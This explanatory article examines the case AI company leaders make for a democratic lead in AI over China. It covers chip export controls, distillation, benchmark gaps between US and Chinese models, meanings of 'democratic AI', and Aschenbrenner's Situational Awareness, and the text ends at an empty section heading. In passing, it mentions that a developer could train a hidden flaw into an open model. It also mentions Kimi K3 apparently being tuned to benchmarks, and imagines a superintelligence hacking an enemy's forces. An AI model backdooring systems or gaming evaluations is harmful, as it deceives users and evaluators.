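# AI company leaders' case for a democratic lead in AI, and what governments made of it

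## Background: the companies, the chips and earlier talk of a race

Since 2023 the heads of several American artificial intelligence companies have urged the US government and its allies to make sure that democracies, not China, build the most powerful AI systems first. They have made this case in congressional testimony, newspaper articles, long essays and policy papers, usually while asking for measures such as tighter limits on selling advanced chips to China and faster construction of data centres at home. Critics answer that the case suits the companies' commercial interests, that the leaders exaggerate the value of a short lead, and that their argument may help bring about the race they warn of. Governments have followed some of their recommendations and rejected others.

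Five people have made the case most prominently. Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI until the end of 2020, then co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and became its chief executive. Jack Clark, a former technology journalist, ran policy at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic with Amodei; he also writes a newsletter, *Import AI*. Alexandr Wang co-founded Scale AI, which prepares the data that AI developers train on and sells services to the US military, and moved to Meta in 2025 to lead its work on superintelligence. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on safety at OpenAI until the company dismissed him in April 2024. Two months later he published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays on AI and national security, and he later started an investment fund. All five run, founded or invest in businesses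 that gain if governments accept their arguments.

### What the terms mean

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Customers can use a "closed" model only through the developer's own service. Developers of "open-weight" models publish the weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and run the models.

Three further terms describe systems that are not generally agreed to exist yet. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that does most cognitive work as well as skilled people do, but OpenAI's 2018 charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Amodei finds "AGI" imprecise and prefers "powerful AI", by which he means AI beyond top experts in most fields, running in millions of copies at once. He calls this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter".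 Superintelligence means AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task.

The choice of term affects the argument about who must be first, because each term sets a different goal. A few months' lead matters more to someone who expects superintelligence soon after AGI than to someone who expects gradual improvement. Even the companies are uneasy about the racing metaphor. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that sketches two possible outcomes of the US–China competition, warns that "race" suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. It describes a continuing contest for advantage instead.

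### Why chips, and who controls them

Compute is the processing power that developers use to train AI models and run them for users. It comes mostly from specialised chips, and a frontier model needs tens of thousands of them. Anthropic calls compute the most important ingredient of frontier AI. It says that model capability has risen with compute for more than a decade and that most of the gains have come from using more of it. The company also argues that better algorithms do not get around a shortage of compute, because finding them takes many experiments, which need compute too.

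Governments also focus on chips because the other inputs to AI are hard to withhold. Algorithmic ideas spread through published papers and the people who know them. American and Chinese companies train largely on the same, mostly Western, internet, according to *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, an essay by Qian, who researches Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI. Talent does favour the United States, but Washington doesn't decide where researchers work. Qian reports that of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at US institutions in 2019, 87 were still at US institutions in 2025. Chips are physical objects that customs officers can stop, and very few firms can make the best ones. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and one Dutch company, ASML, builds the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. A handful of friendly governments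 can therefore cut off the supply.

The United States began restricting China's access to advanced chips on 7 October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes and enforces the rules on sensitive exports, required a licence to sell China chips above a set performance level or equipment for making advanced chips, and told exporters to expect refusals. It also barred Americans from helping Chinese plants make advanced chips without permission, and extended the licence rule to many chips that foreign firms make with American technology. The departments of State, Defense and Energy also review licence applications. Congress passed the underlying law in 2018 and can change it, while the president can direct the bureau to tighten or relax the rules, as both Joe Biden and Donald Trump have done.

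How much the controls achieve is disputed. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps that puts Huawei, China's main chip designer, at 4% of Nvidia's total computing output in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, from November 2026, lists Huawei's coming Ascend 950DT chip at two quadrillion low-precision operations a second and Nvidia's Rubin at 50 quadrillion. Yet Chinese developers have found ways around the controls. A syndicated story carried by NDTV, the Indian broadcaster, in September 2026 described smuggling through Southeast Asia and Chinese firms remotely renting American chips in data centres there, which is harder to stop. Robert Lea, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, sees the progress of Chinese laboratories on domestic hardware as a reason to question whether the restrictions work at all, according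 to The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains*.

The other route the companies complain about is distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one and so copies part of its ability cheaply. A company can properly use its own large model to teach a smaller one. The dispute concerns copying without permission. In September 2026 Anthropic alleged that Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, had sent close to 300,000 of its users' requests to Claude and presented the answers as its own model's, NDTV reported. On 8 September the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from American models, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Beijing called the American claims groundless.

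The companies' argument relies heavily on distillation. Anthropic credits the controls if Chinese models lag, and points to distillation, loopholes and Chinese talent if they stay close. Both explanations may be right, but together they fit either result, which makes them hard to test from the size of the gap alone.

### Talk of a race before 2023

The idea of an AI race with China predates the five speakers' arguments. In July 2017 China's State Council published a national AI plan that aimed to match the leading countries by 2020, achieve major breakthroughs by 2025 and make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. On 1 September of that year Vladimir Putin told Russian schoolchildren that whoever leads in AI will rule the world. People often quote this line but usually leave out his next remarks, that he would not want anyone to hold a monopoly and that Russia would share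 its knowledge.

In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which worked from 2019 to 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired it, with Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defence, as vice-chair. In their final report, in March 2021, the commissioners warned that the United States was not ready to defend itself or compete in the age of AI. They recommended that it stay at least two generations ahead of China in chipmaking and work with the Netherlands and Japan to keep China from getting the most advanced chipmaking machines.

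This order of events limits how much influence can be credited to the companies. When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the Chinese plan was five years old, the commission had long since reported, and the chip controls had been in force for nearly eight weeks. An official who said in 2024 that America must stay ahead of China in AI may have been repeating what Washington already believed. Company leaders sometimes seem to have taken their wording from government. In September 2026 Amodei urged democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", a phrase that NDTV traced to the Biden administration. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said nearly the same about chips in September 2022, three weeks before the controls, at an event hosted by Schmidt's new think tank.

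Evidence that the companies influenced governments therefore has to be more specific than a shared fear of China, such as a policy that no official had proposed before the companies did, or a change of position soon after their advice. Industry was also involved in the earlier period, when the commission's members included executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. After 2022, the frontier companies could mainly add the claim that AGI was close, and the authority of people who were building it.

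### Main texts and decisions since 2023

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May–July 2023 | Altman and Amodei testify to a Senate subcommittee; Wang testifies to a House one on AI and the military |
| October 2023 | The Commerce Department tightens the chip rule of 2022 |
| May 2024 | US and Chinese officials hold their first government talks on AI |
| June 2024 | Aschenbrenner publishes *Situational Awareness* |
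| July 2024 | Altman argues in the *Washington Post* for a "democratic vision" of AI |
| October 2024 | Amodei publishes *Machines of Loving Grace*, with its "entente" strategy; Biden signs a national security memorandum on AI |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration issues a worldwide licensing system for AI chips; DeepSeek, a Chinese company, releases its R1 model |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration drops the worldwide system |
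| July 2025 | Trump publishes America's AI Action Plan |
| December 2025 | Trump says he will let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to China |
| January 2026 | Amodei publishes *The Adolescence of Technology* |
| 14 May 2026 | Anthropic publishes *2028* |
| September 2026 | Amodei publishes "We Must Pace the Frontier"; Xi Jinping visits Washington, with AI on the agenda |
| By late November 2026 | The Commerce Department tightens its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms, Tom's Hardware reports |

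### How far behind Chinese models are

In this debate, a lead is the number of months a follower needs, at its present pace, to reach the leader's present capability. Testers cannot observe this directly, so they find the older American model that a new Chinese model matches and count the months between the two releases. This gives the same answer only if the follower keeps up its pace.

The US government does this through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests models for the Commerce Department. In April 2026 CAISI (2026) ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated, on nine benchmarks, and concluded that it performed like OpenAI's GPT-5, a model about eight months older. To combine the scores CAISI borrowed a method from the design of school examinations. It treats each model *i* as a student with ability θ*ᵢ* and each task *j* as a question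 with difficulty δ*ⱼ*, and estimates both from the results, on the assumption that

p*ᵢⱼ* = σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*),

where p is the chance of success and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. On the resulting scale V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5, the best American model in the comparison, 1260, each give or take 28. Since 400 points multiply the odds of success by ten, the difference means odds about 14 times better. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 times in 100.

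Those error margins do not cover the choice of benchmarks, which matters more. On the tests that DeepSeek chose to report, V4 Pro looked only about two months behind. CAISI chose its own tests before seeing results and included some that were not public, so that a developer could not easily have trained on them. On one of these, which asks a model to rewrite software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a set of competition mathematics problems, the scores were 97% and 100%.

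CAISI is not neutral, since the AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models and its remit includes advancing American leadership. In *China is falling behind in the AI race* (May 2026), The Decoder suspected a political agenda and objected that an independent index showed a steady gap where CAISI's chart showed a widening one. This objection weakens the case for a widening gap more than it weakens CAISI's eight-month estimate, which is close to other measurements. Epoch AI, a research institute that keeps its own index of capabilities, found that Chinese models had trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. In July, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched a Chinese model from June 2026 to an American one from December 2025, a gap of about six months. On cyber tasks alone, UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, put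 the same model four to seven months behind. It had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models from 2025.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) says the gap between the top American and Chinese models "has closed almost completely", and The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) puts it at 2.7%. Lea estimated 3% in October, from scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on a benchmark called LiveBench. These percentages are differences in score and cannot be converted into months. When the best models are all near the top of a test, a small difference in score can hide a large difference in ability, as the mathematics results above show. The Stanford report also warns that benchmarks are not keeping up with progress.

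Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, shows how a ranking can mislead. The Korea Times reported that it entered one widely used index in third place and had dropped to ninth by mid-September as American companies released new models. In *Import AI 465*, Clark (2026) suspected that Moonshot had tuned the model to popular benchmarks in a way that somewhat reduced its general ability. Clark works for a competitor, but government testers also found the model weaker than its ranking suggested, at least in cybersecurity. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5.

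Tom's Hardware reported that by late November Epoch AI put a leading Chinese model, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. The same article gave a figure of nine months, but only as a projection if the curbs on distillation prove effective. Six to eight months is the best-supported figure for general capability in 2026, and four is defensible for some tasks. All of these estimates compare models that testers could access, so they leave out any that companies on either side keep in-house. Anthropic, for example, gave its Mythos Preview model only to selected partners in April. In its paper, Anthropic describes the American lead as "at least several months" and asks Washington for policies that would extend it to between 12 and 24 months.

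## What "democratic AI" means

OpenAI uses the term "democratic AI" for the technology in which it wants the United States and its allies to lead. Altman's opinion article *Who will control the future of AI?*, which the *Washington Post* published on 25 July 2024, made the phrase prominent. He described two possible futures. In one, the United States and its allies build AI, spread its benefits and open access to it. In the other, governments or movements that do not share their values use AI to entrench and extend their power. "There is no third option," he wrote. He predicted that authoritarian governments would keep the scientific, medical and educational benefits of AI to themselves and, if they took the lead, would force companies to hand over user data, spy on their citizens in new ways and build cyberweapons.

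Altman made four requests. He wanted companies and the government to protect model weights and training data from hackers, so that the coalition kept its lead. He wanted far more data centres and power plants, with public help to build them, and more spending on training engineers. He called for "commercial diplomacy", with clear rules on export controls and foreign investment, including which chips, data and code companies may place in data centres abroad. Last, he wanted new international bodies to set norms, and suggested the International Atomic Energy Agency and ICANN, the non-profit organisation that coordinates internet addresses, as models. He wrote that this would require a continuing dialogue with China. He also suggested a fund to help countries buy computing capacity if they kept to "democratic AI protocols", but in the article he did not define democratic AI or say what the protocols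 would contain.

OpenAI supplied a definition the next year. On 13 March 2025 it answered a White House request for ideas for the AI Action Plan, in a submission signed by Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs. Lehane (2025) described democratic AI as AI shaped by principles that America has always stood for, and named three of them:

- a free market with fair competition
- freedom for developers and users to direct AI tools as they see fit, in exchange for following common-sense safety standards
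- a bar on governments using AI to amass power, control their citizens or coerce other states

Lehane opened the submission with a line from one of Trump's executive orders about sustaining "America's global dominance". He asked for relief from state AI laws, looser copyright limits on training data, help with infrastructure, faster government purchasing and revised export controls. Unlike Altman, he did not call for dialogue with China.

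### Four senses of the phrase

OpenAI's leaders have used "democratic" in at least four senses, and a system can fit one of them without fitting the others.

The simplest definition goes by origin and counts AI as democratic if a company in a democracy built it. Altman relied on this in 2024 when he wrote that democratic AI was ahead "because our political system has empowered U.S. companies, entrepreneurs and academics". Anyone can check where a developer is based, but that reveals little about how its product behaves, since a firm in a democracy can sell surveillance software.

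A second sense is accountability, meaning that the public can change the rules an AI system follows. In 2016 Altman told *The New Yorker* that OpenAI was planning a way for much of the world to elect representatives to a new governance board. Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, a polemic from September 2026, points out that OpenAI never created it. The Preamble's *The Myth of "Democratic AI"* gives two examples of real accountability, the citizens' juries that Taiwan convened to set rules for Uber and the European Union's ban on social scoring by AI. When OpenAI began promoting "democratic AI" abroad in May 2025, one observer told *The Christian Science Monitor* that he doubted the company meant mass participation in design or decisions.

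Another sense is user freedom, which is closest to Lehane's second and third principles. Technology companies often say "democratise" when they mean that many people can use a product. Altman told Politico in October 2026 that AI has to be "democratized and put into people's hands", as Common Dreams' *'Freaking Insane'* (2026) reported. This freedom can exist without accountability, because a customer who can ask ChatGPT almost anything still has no vote on how OpenAI trains it.

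In its last sense, "democratic AI" means AI supplied by the United States. In a note on security for its programme of partnerships with foreign governments, OpenAI listed among its aims a coalition to promote "U.S.-built democratic AI". Altman put it more bluntly to a Senate committee in May 2025, saying "We want the whole world on the US stack", meaning American products from the chips to the applications (Hendrix, 2025, *OpenAI Is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell "Democratic AI"*).

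None of these is the same as American dominance, which requires the United States to rank first. If a French company overtook OpenAI, AI built in a democracy would still be ahead, but American dominance would be over. Lehane treated the two goals as one when he quoted Trump's line about dominance above a proposal for AI built on democratic principles.

Sovereign AI means a state's control of its own systems, and autocracies want it as much as democracies do. OpenAI (2025) offered partner countries data centres on their own soil, which it said would support the sovereignty of their data. But storing data at home does not give a country control over the model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department placed two of Anthropic's newest models under an export control. Page's *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (2026) reports that Anthropic understood this to bar every foreign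 national from using them and disabled both for all its customers. A foreign ministry that depended on them would have lost them overnight, wherever its data was. Prospect's *Trump's Anthropic spat has made the case for AI sovereignty* (2026) predicts that such bans will push governments to develop their own tools, possibly from Chinese code.

### Three hard cases

| Case | Built in a democracy? | Can voters change its rules? | Are users free to direct it? | Does an American firm supply it? |
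|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese open-weight model on a user's own machines | No | Only for copies in their own country | Mostly | No |
| An American model hosted by a monarchy | Yes | Not the people living there | Depends on the host's terms | Yes |
| An American company that writes its own rules | Yes | Only by passing laws | Until the company changes its mind | Yes |

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026. The model has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to News Anyway's *Sam Altman warns against AI power concentration, but leads a closed-model giant* (2026), so in practice only those with a great deal of hardware can use it. They can inspect the model, alter it and keep it permanently, which customers of closed American models cannot do.

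Lehane had made two main objections to an earlier Chinese open model, DeepSeek's R1. He wrote that Chinese law obliges the company to hand over user data, and that the Communist Party could compel it to manipulate its models to cause harm. The data objection applies only to people who use DeepSeek's own service, since running the downloaded weights on a private machine sends the company nothing. The fear of manipulation is harder to dismiss, because a developer could train a hidden flaw into a model before releasing it. The Preamble notes that DeepSeek's models also operate under Beijing's censorship rules.

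After Kimi K3 came out, some American officials called for restrictions on access to Chinese models. Restrictions would protect American supply but reduce user freedom, and OpenAI has not clearly chosen between these two aims. It sells closed models but has also released two open-weight ones. In July 2026 it signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint industry letter that compares open models to the open-source software that most of the internet runs on. News Anyway reports that the signatories asked policymakers not to restrict open-weight models.

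OpenAI is building a very large data centre in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates, which is a monarchy. Executives on the project have described Arabic training data that leaves out "culturally or religiously sensitive" material, according to The Preamble. Kat Duffy of the Council on Foreign Relations told the magazine that "you can't conflate governments and humans", and that a company serving a government that denies free expression is helping it consolidate control. OpenAI's third principle, which opposes governments using AI to control their citizens, seems to require strict conditions on the host government.

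Lehane's proposals for export controls did not require countries receiving chips to be democracies. He wanted to keep the three tiers of countries in the Biden administration's chip-licensing system but put many more countries in the top one, including American allies and countries committed to democratic AI principles. The middle tier would hold only countries with a record of letting controlled chips leak to China. The bottom tier would hold China and a small group of countries aligned with it or under an American arms embargo. An autocracy that guarded its chips and kept its distance from Beijing could therefore avoid both lower tiers. Lehane would presumably reply, as he did on infrastructure, that money which does not go to American projects will go to projects shaped by the Chinese Communist Party. That is a reason to supply the Emirates in order to limit Chinese influence, but it has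 little to do with the freedom of people who live there.

The private company in the last case is OpenAI. In the principles it published in April 2026, OpenAI said it could imagine periods when it would have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", and promised to be open about when and why its principles change. Users would be told of such a change but would not vote on it. Voters could still act through their legislatures, and Lehane counted 781 AI bills introduced in American states in early 2025. He asked for a voluntary federal partnership that would shield participating companies from state rules on the security of frontier models, arguing that states can enforce their laws against American firms much more easily than against Chinese ones. He acknowledged that only Congress could override the states, so elected representatives would decide whether to replace binding state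 rules with optional federal ones.

### Whose interests it serves

Critics accused Altman of commercial motives as soon as his article appeared. Scott Bade, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, said in GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington* that Altman wanted to present the AI sector as a national champion. Bade said every emerging technology industry tells Washington that it deserves subsidies because it is essential to American power. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell said Altman worried about hackers stealing training data from AI companies, but not about AI companies taking that data from the people who created it.

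The 2025 submission gave critics more to object to. Lehane urged the government to think about the world as a business thinks about customers, comparing the "total addressable market" (every country except China and its few allies) with the "serviceable addressable market" (countries that would prefer to build on American or allied systems). He also tied democratic AI to copyright. If Chinese developers could train on everything while American companies lost fair use, the doctrine that permits some copying without the owner's consent, "the race for AI is effectively over", he wrote. But if computing power matters more than anything else, as Anthropic maintains, an American copyright ruling would be unlikely to end the race by itself, even though it would not bind laboratories in Beijing.

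OpenAI does not accept that its interests conflict with its principles. It counts a free market among democratic principles, and said in 2025 that its principles together spread the benefits of AI widely and discourage the concentration of power. Altman said on a podcast in 2026 that "abundant intelligence" would bring great prosperity as long as it did not lead to "a weird power concentration". The Decoder, however, wrote that the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 also serve as a justification for the company's business decisions.

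A company can be right about a policy that benefits it, so a better test of its sincerity is whether it acts on its principles when doing so hurts its business. OpenAI's record is mixed. It has given away two models, and it would bar China from all American AI. Elsewhere in the submission, it asked the government to remove limits that voters or copyright owners might have placed on what it could build or sell. Anthropic's refusal in 2026 to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance is stronger evidence of sincerity, because Trump responded by telling federal agencies to stop using its products. However, Prospect thinks the refusal also won Anthropic customers.

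### Is there a third option?

Altman did not set out his two-futures argument step by step. It seems to need four premises:

1. One side will lead in AI, and the leader will decide how the rest of the world gets it.
2. Only a US-led coalition or authoritarian governments can be that leader.
3. An authoritarian leader would use AI to entrench and extend its power.
4. A US-led coalition would spread the benefits and open access.

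The premise about authoritarian leaders is the most plausible, at least for surveillance. The Preamble cites a study in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* that found less unrest in cities after they adopted AI surveillance. Altman's forecast that such governments would hoard the technology looks weaker. Most big Chinese AI companies publish their models' weights, as TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'* observed in August 2026, while OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed. This may not last, because a company that is behind can win users by giving its models away and might stop once it is ahead.

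What a US-led coalition would do with its lead depends on future companies and presidents, and the June 2026 order against Anthropic's models shows how quickly Washington can close access. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament quoted by Hendrix, believes that American technology companies, by supporting the Trump administration, are already helping to undo an international order based on law and democracy. Whether or not she is right, Altman's argument has a gap. His two futures differ both in who leads and in whether power spreads or concentrates. Those are separate questions, and he described only two of the four possible combinations, leaving out an American lead that concentrates power.

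Altman has since come close to describing it himself. OpenAI (2026) made "democratization" the first principle of its policy agenda and defined it as resisting the consolidation of power "in the hands of the few", a danger that need not come from abroad. By August, Altman was presenting the choice as one between "AI authoritarianism" and liberty, and saying that control of AI by any single company or government would be "very, very bad". TechRadar took related remarks to be aimed at Amodei. Yet as late as July, the contest between democracies and authoritarian governments was still central to Altman's case, according to *Sam Altman renews his 'democratic AI' pitch* (Stan, 2026).

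Only American and Chinese companies are at the frontier of AI today, so Lehane had a point when he told Axios (*OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*, 2025) that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI. But a country can buy from both American and Chinese companies, or run a Chinese open model on American chips. Hendrix notes that many Europeans want their own technology stack and that India hopes to offer a third way. He also suggests that frontier models could become a commodity, in which case no country's firms would dominate.

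Some proposals do not depend on who is ahead. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reported that in July 2026 Mark Zuckerberg of Meta argued for making superintelligence so widely available that no handful of companies or governments could control it. The same day, more than 1,200 employees of frontier laboratories asked Washington to create international tools for deliberately slowing development. Altman's 2024 article, which included dialogue with China and an international agency, also allowed for more cooperation than the phrase "no third option" suggests.

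The two futures therefore leave out the present situation, in which Chinese models trail American ones by some months and customers can use either. They would come much closer to covering all the possibilities if whoever gained a lead could use it to stop everyone else from catching up. Altman assumed something like this in 2024 without arguing for it, though Aschenbrenner had argued for it at length a month earlier.

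## Would a short lead be decisive? The argument of Situational Awareness

A decisive advantage is a technical lead large enough to let one state prevail over all its rivals. In June 2024 Aschenbrenner argued that superintelligence would give one to whichever country built it first, and that this country might need to be only a year or two ahead, or even a few months. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) warned that his 165 pages rely on "lots of speculation and projection", and he concedes that his margins of error are large. But he gave dates and numbers, so other people can check much of his reasoning. It has five premises:

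1. By about 2027, AI will be able to do the work of an AI researcher or engineer.
2. Millions of copies will then do AI research and fit about a decade of progress in algorithms into a year or less, which will produce superintelligence.
3. Superintelligence will speed up military technology so much that a lead of one to three years, and perhaps of months, will be decisive.
4. China can compete by building faster than the United States and by stealing American algorithms or finished models.
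5. The US government will therefore have to secure the laboratories, and will take charge of the work in some form by 2027 or 2028.

The argument of *Situational Awareness* depends mostly on its claim that a short lead would give a decisive military advantage. If a short lead is not decisive, the United States could fall behind for a time and recover, as countries have done with other technologies, and the case for a government takeover would be much less urgent.

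### Counting orders of magnitude

Aschenbrenner bases his forecast for 2027 on what he calls counting the OOMs, or orders of magnitude, each of which is a tenfold increase. He counts growth in "effective compute", which combines the processing power developers use in training with algorithmic improvements that let them get the same result from less of it. These gains multiply, so their OOMs add.

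In *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the opening chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he puts the long-run growth of each at about half an OOM a year. Over the four years from GPT-4 in 2023 to the end of 2027, that gives

(4 × 0.5) + (4 × 0.5) = 4 OOMs,

a 10,000-fold increase. He thought companies would spend more than the trend implied, so he allowed two to three OOMs for computing power and one to three for algorithms. That makes a range of three to six, and his best guess was about five, or 100,000-fold. By his estimate GPT-4 was 4.5 to six OOMs ahead of GPT-2, a model from 2019. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a smart high-school student, and reasoned that another jump of that size could produce something as good as an expert with a doctorate. He also expected gains from "unhobbling", his word for removing obvious handicaps, for instance by letting a model work through a problem in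 steps or use a computer.

The arithmetic is easy to accept, but converting OOMs into school grades is harder to justify. Trent Kannegieter (2024) objected to the conversion two months later in *AI Timelines and National Security*, on the national security site Lawfare. He pointed out that models beat teenagers at some tasks and fail at others that any teenager can do, so a single scale for both hides important differences between them. He also doubted that models could reason, that developers would find enough good data, and that anyone knew how to stop models from inventing facts. As evidence on reasoning, he cited ARC, a set of abstract puzzles on which the best model scored 43% and people averaged 84%.

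That evidence was soon out of date. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 87.5% on the puzzles, though at great expense. Aschenbrenner had also predicted that models would soon master GPQA, a test of graduate-level science on which the best score was then about 60%. By May 2026 the best score was 94.3%, according to the blogger Philipp Dubach, who judged in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* (2026) that most of Aschenbrenner's forecasts about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course. Kannegieter's complaint about the single scale has held up better, because high test scores do not show that a system can do a whole job reliably.

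The forecast's successes have also come less from the part that Aschenbrenner could count. AGI Friday's *Retrospective Book Review* (2025), by a newsletter writer who read the essays with friends a year after they came out, found that making models bigger had disappointed, while unhobbling had done better than expected. The writer wondered whether Aschenbrenner would deserve credit if AGI arrived on time but for the reason he had found hardest to quantify. The question matters for more than scoring predictions, because new techniques are harder to forecast than the size of training runs and, as the Chinese response to o1 would show, easier to copy.

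Aschenbrenner's deadline for AGI is the end of 2027, so his premise is still unsettled. He defines AGI as AI that can do the job of an AI researcher.

### A decade of research in a year

If AI systems come to match expert researchers, Aschenbrenner calculates in *From AGI to Superintelligence*, the chips available by then could run the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, and these automated researchers would soon think 10 or even 100 times faster than people do. Human researchers improve algorithms by about half an order of magnitude a year. If automated ones worked ten times faster, they would gain five orders of magnitude in a year, roughly the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He thinks a tenfold acceleration is a modest result to expect from a million times more research effort.

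The main difficulty is that researchers need chips for experiments as well as ideas, and automation would multiply the researchers without adding chips. Aschenbrenner calls this the most important bottleneck. He reports his friend James Bradbury's argument that tens of thousands of academics contribute so little to frontier models because they lack computing power. Aschenbrenner replies that many academics work on the wrong problems and don't know what the companies know. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), five researchers at leading AI companies considered a similar case, in which 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times faster, replaced each employee, a 900-fold increase in mental labour. They expected experiments to be the likely bottleneck, but thought that AI could get significantly more out of the same chips.

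A further objection is that ideas get harder to find. Aschenbrenner, who used to do economic research, accepts this and asks whether they get harder too quickly. His test compares OOMs of progress with the OOMs of research effort that produced them:

r = OOMs of progress ÷ OOMs of effort.

If r is above 1, each improvement lets a company run enough extra automated researchers to find the next one sooner, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows. Algorithms had improved by about two orders of magnitude in four years, while the research staff of a leading laboratory had grown by perhaps one. So r is about 2, well above the threshold for acceleration.

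But this calculation leaves out chips. Suppose that computing power for experiments also grew by two OOMs in those four years, in line with training runs, and that researchers and chips matter equally. Effort then grew by 1.5 OOMs, and r falls to about 1.3. If automation multiplies only the researchers, the half of effort that comes from chips stays fixed and the effective value is about 0.7, so the explosion fizzles. Aschenbrenner argues that better algorithms would let the same chips run more experiments. In this example, that brings the value back to 1.3. He adds that even an explosion that fizzled could begin with a very large jump. The equal weights are only an assumption, but the example shows that the result depends heavily on something nobody has measured well.

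He also gives a slower timetable, in which researchers automate most of the job some time before the rest. Systems that are nearly as good as engineers would make research 1.5 to two times as fast in 2026 or 2027. Systems that do more than 90% of the work would make it three times as fast a year later, and research would reach the tenfold rate in 2028 or 2029.

The evidence from 2026 bears only on the start of that timetable, and it is ambiguous. The amount of code that AI writes inside a company is a poor measure, because a company can produce far more code without reaching the next level of capability any sooner. The gap between American and Chinese models is a more useful sign. If automated research were already pulling the leaders ahead, the gap should be growing, but measurements from 2026 conflict on whether it is. A steady gap would not rule out acceleration, since Chinese companies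 may be speeding up too or copying faster. But until the gap clearly widens, it is hard to argue that American companies already have a self-reinforcing advantage.

### What a few months would buy

Aschenbrenner's historical example of a decisive lead is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, and it was dug in. In *The Free World Must Prevail* he recounts how an American-led coalition of about the same size destroyed it in a 100-hour ground war, losing 31 tanks while Iraq lost more than 3,000. He attributes this to a lead of 20 to 30 years in guided weapons, sensors and stealth aircraft. He argues that superintelligence could fit a century of military progress into less than a decade, so a lead of one to three years could have the same effect.

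His own numbers suggest that a lead of months would usually be too short to be decisive. A century of progress in a decade is ten times the normal speed, so a lead of two or three years is worth 20 to 30 years of ordinary progress, as he says. But the American lead over China in 2026 was about six to eight months, which at the same rate is worth five to seven years. For that lead to give the US an advantage like the one it had in the Gulf War, military technology would have to advance 30 to 60 times faster than normal.

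Technology did not win the Gulf War alone. The American air force first used laser-guided bombs in Vietnam in 1968, but fewer than a tenth of the coalition's bombs in 1991 were guided. The ground war followed more than five weeks of bombing. The military analyst Stephen Biddle argued in 1996 that Iraqi mistakes, such as badly prepared positions, had let superior weapons take full effect. He noted that American marines in older tanks also suffered few losses. Britain introduced the tank in 1916, but in 1940 Germany defeated British and French forces that had more tanks, because it had organised its own better.

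Armies can adopt new weapons quickly when they are losing men every day. Ukraine was making more than a million drones a year within three years of Russia's full-scale invasion. But the two sides copied each other, and neither gained a decisive advantage. In peacetime, politics can also interrupt adoption, even when a country has the best model. Dubach writes that Claude was the first AI model the Pentagon allowed on its classified networks. In 2026, however, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

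Aschenbrenner makes a separate argument that a lead of months could be decisive, and he limits it to a rapid intelligence explosion. He suggests that the first superintelligence could then win before anyone built new armies around it, by hacking into an enemy's forces and shutting them down, or by threatening the enemy's leaders with swarms of small drones. Cyberattack is the most plausible route, because software doesn't have to be manufactured. The strongest American models got much further than Moonshot's Kimi K3 in the British test that simulates an attack on a company network, so a gap of months can already make a real difference to an attacker. But no army is actively defending the network in that test. Shutting down the armed forces of a nuclear power is much harder, because such a country can disconnect its systems and will have its own AI to find the holes in them, and because the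 attacker would have to succeed almost everywhere at once.

If a country instead needed two years to turn superintelligence into weapons, a rival seven months behind would have its own superintelligence long before the leader had those weapons. The leader would still be ahead when the weapons were ready, but its opponent would also be changing fast, unlike Iraq.

### Inventing a technology and spreading it

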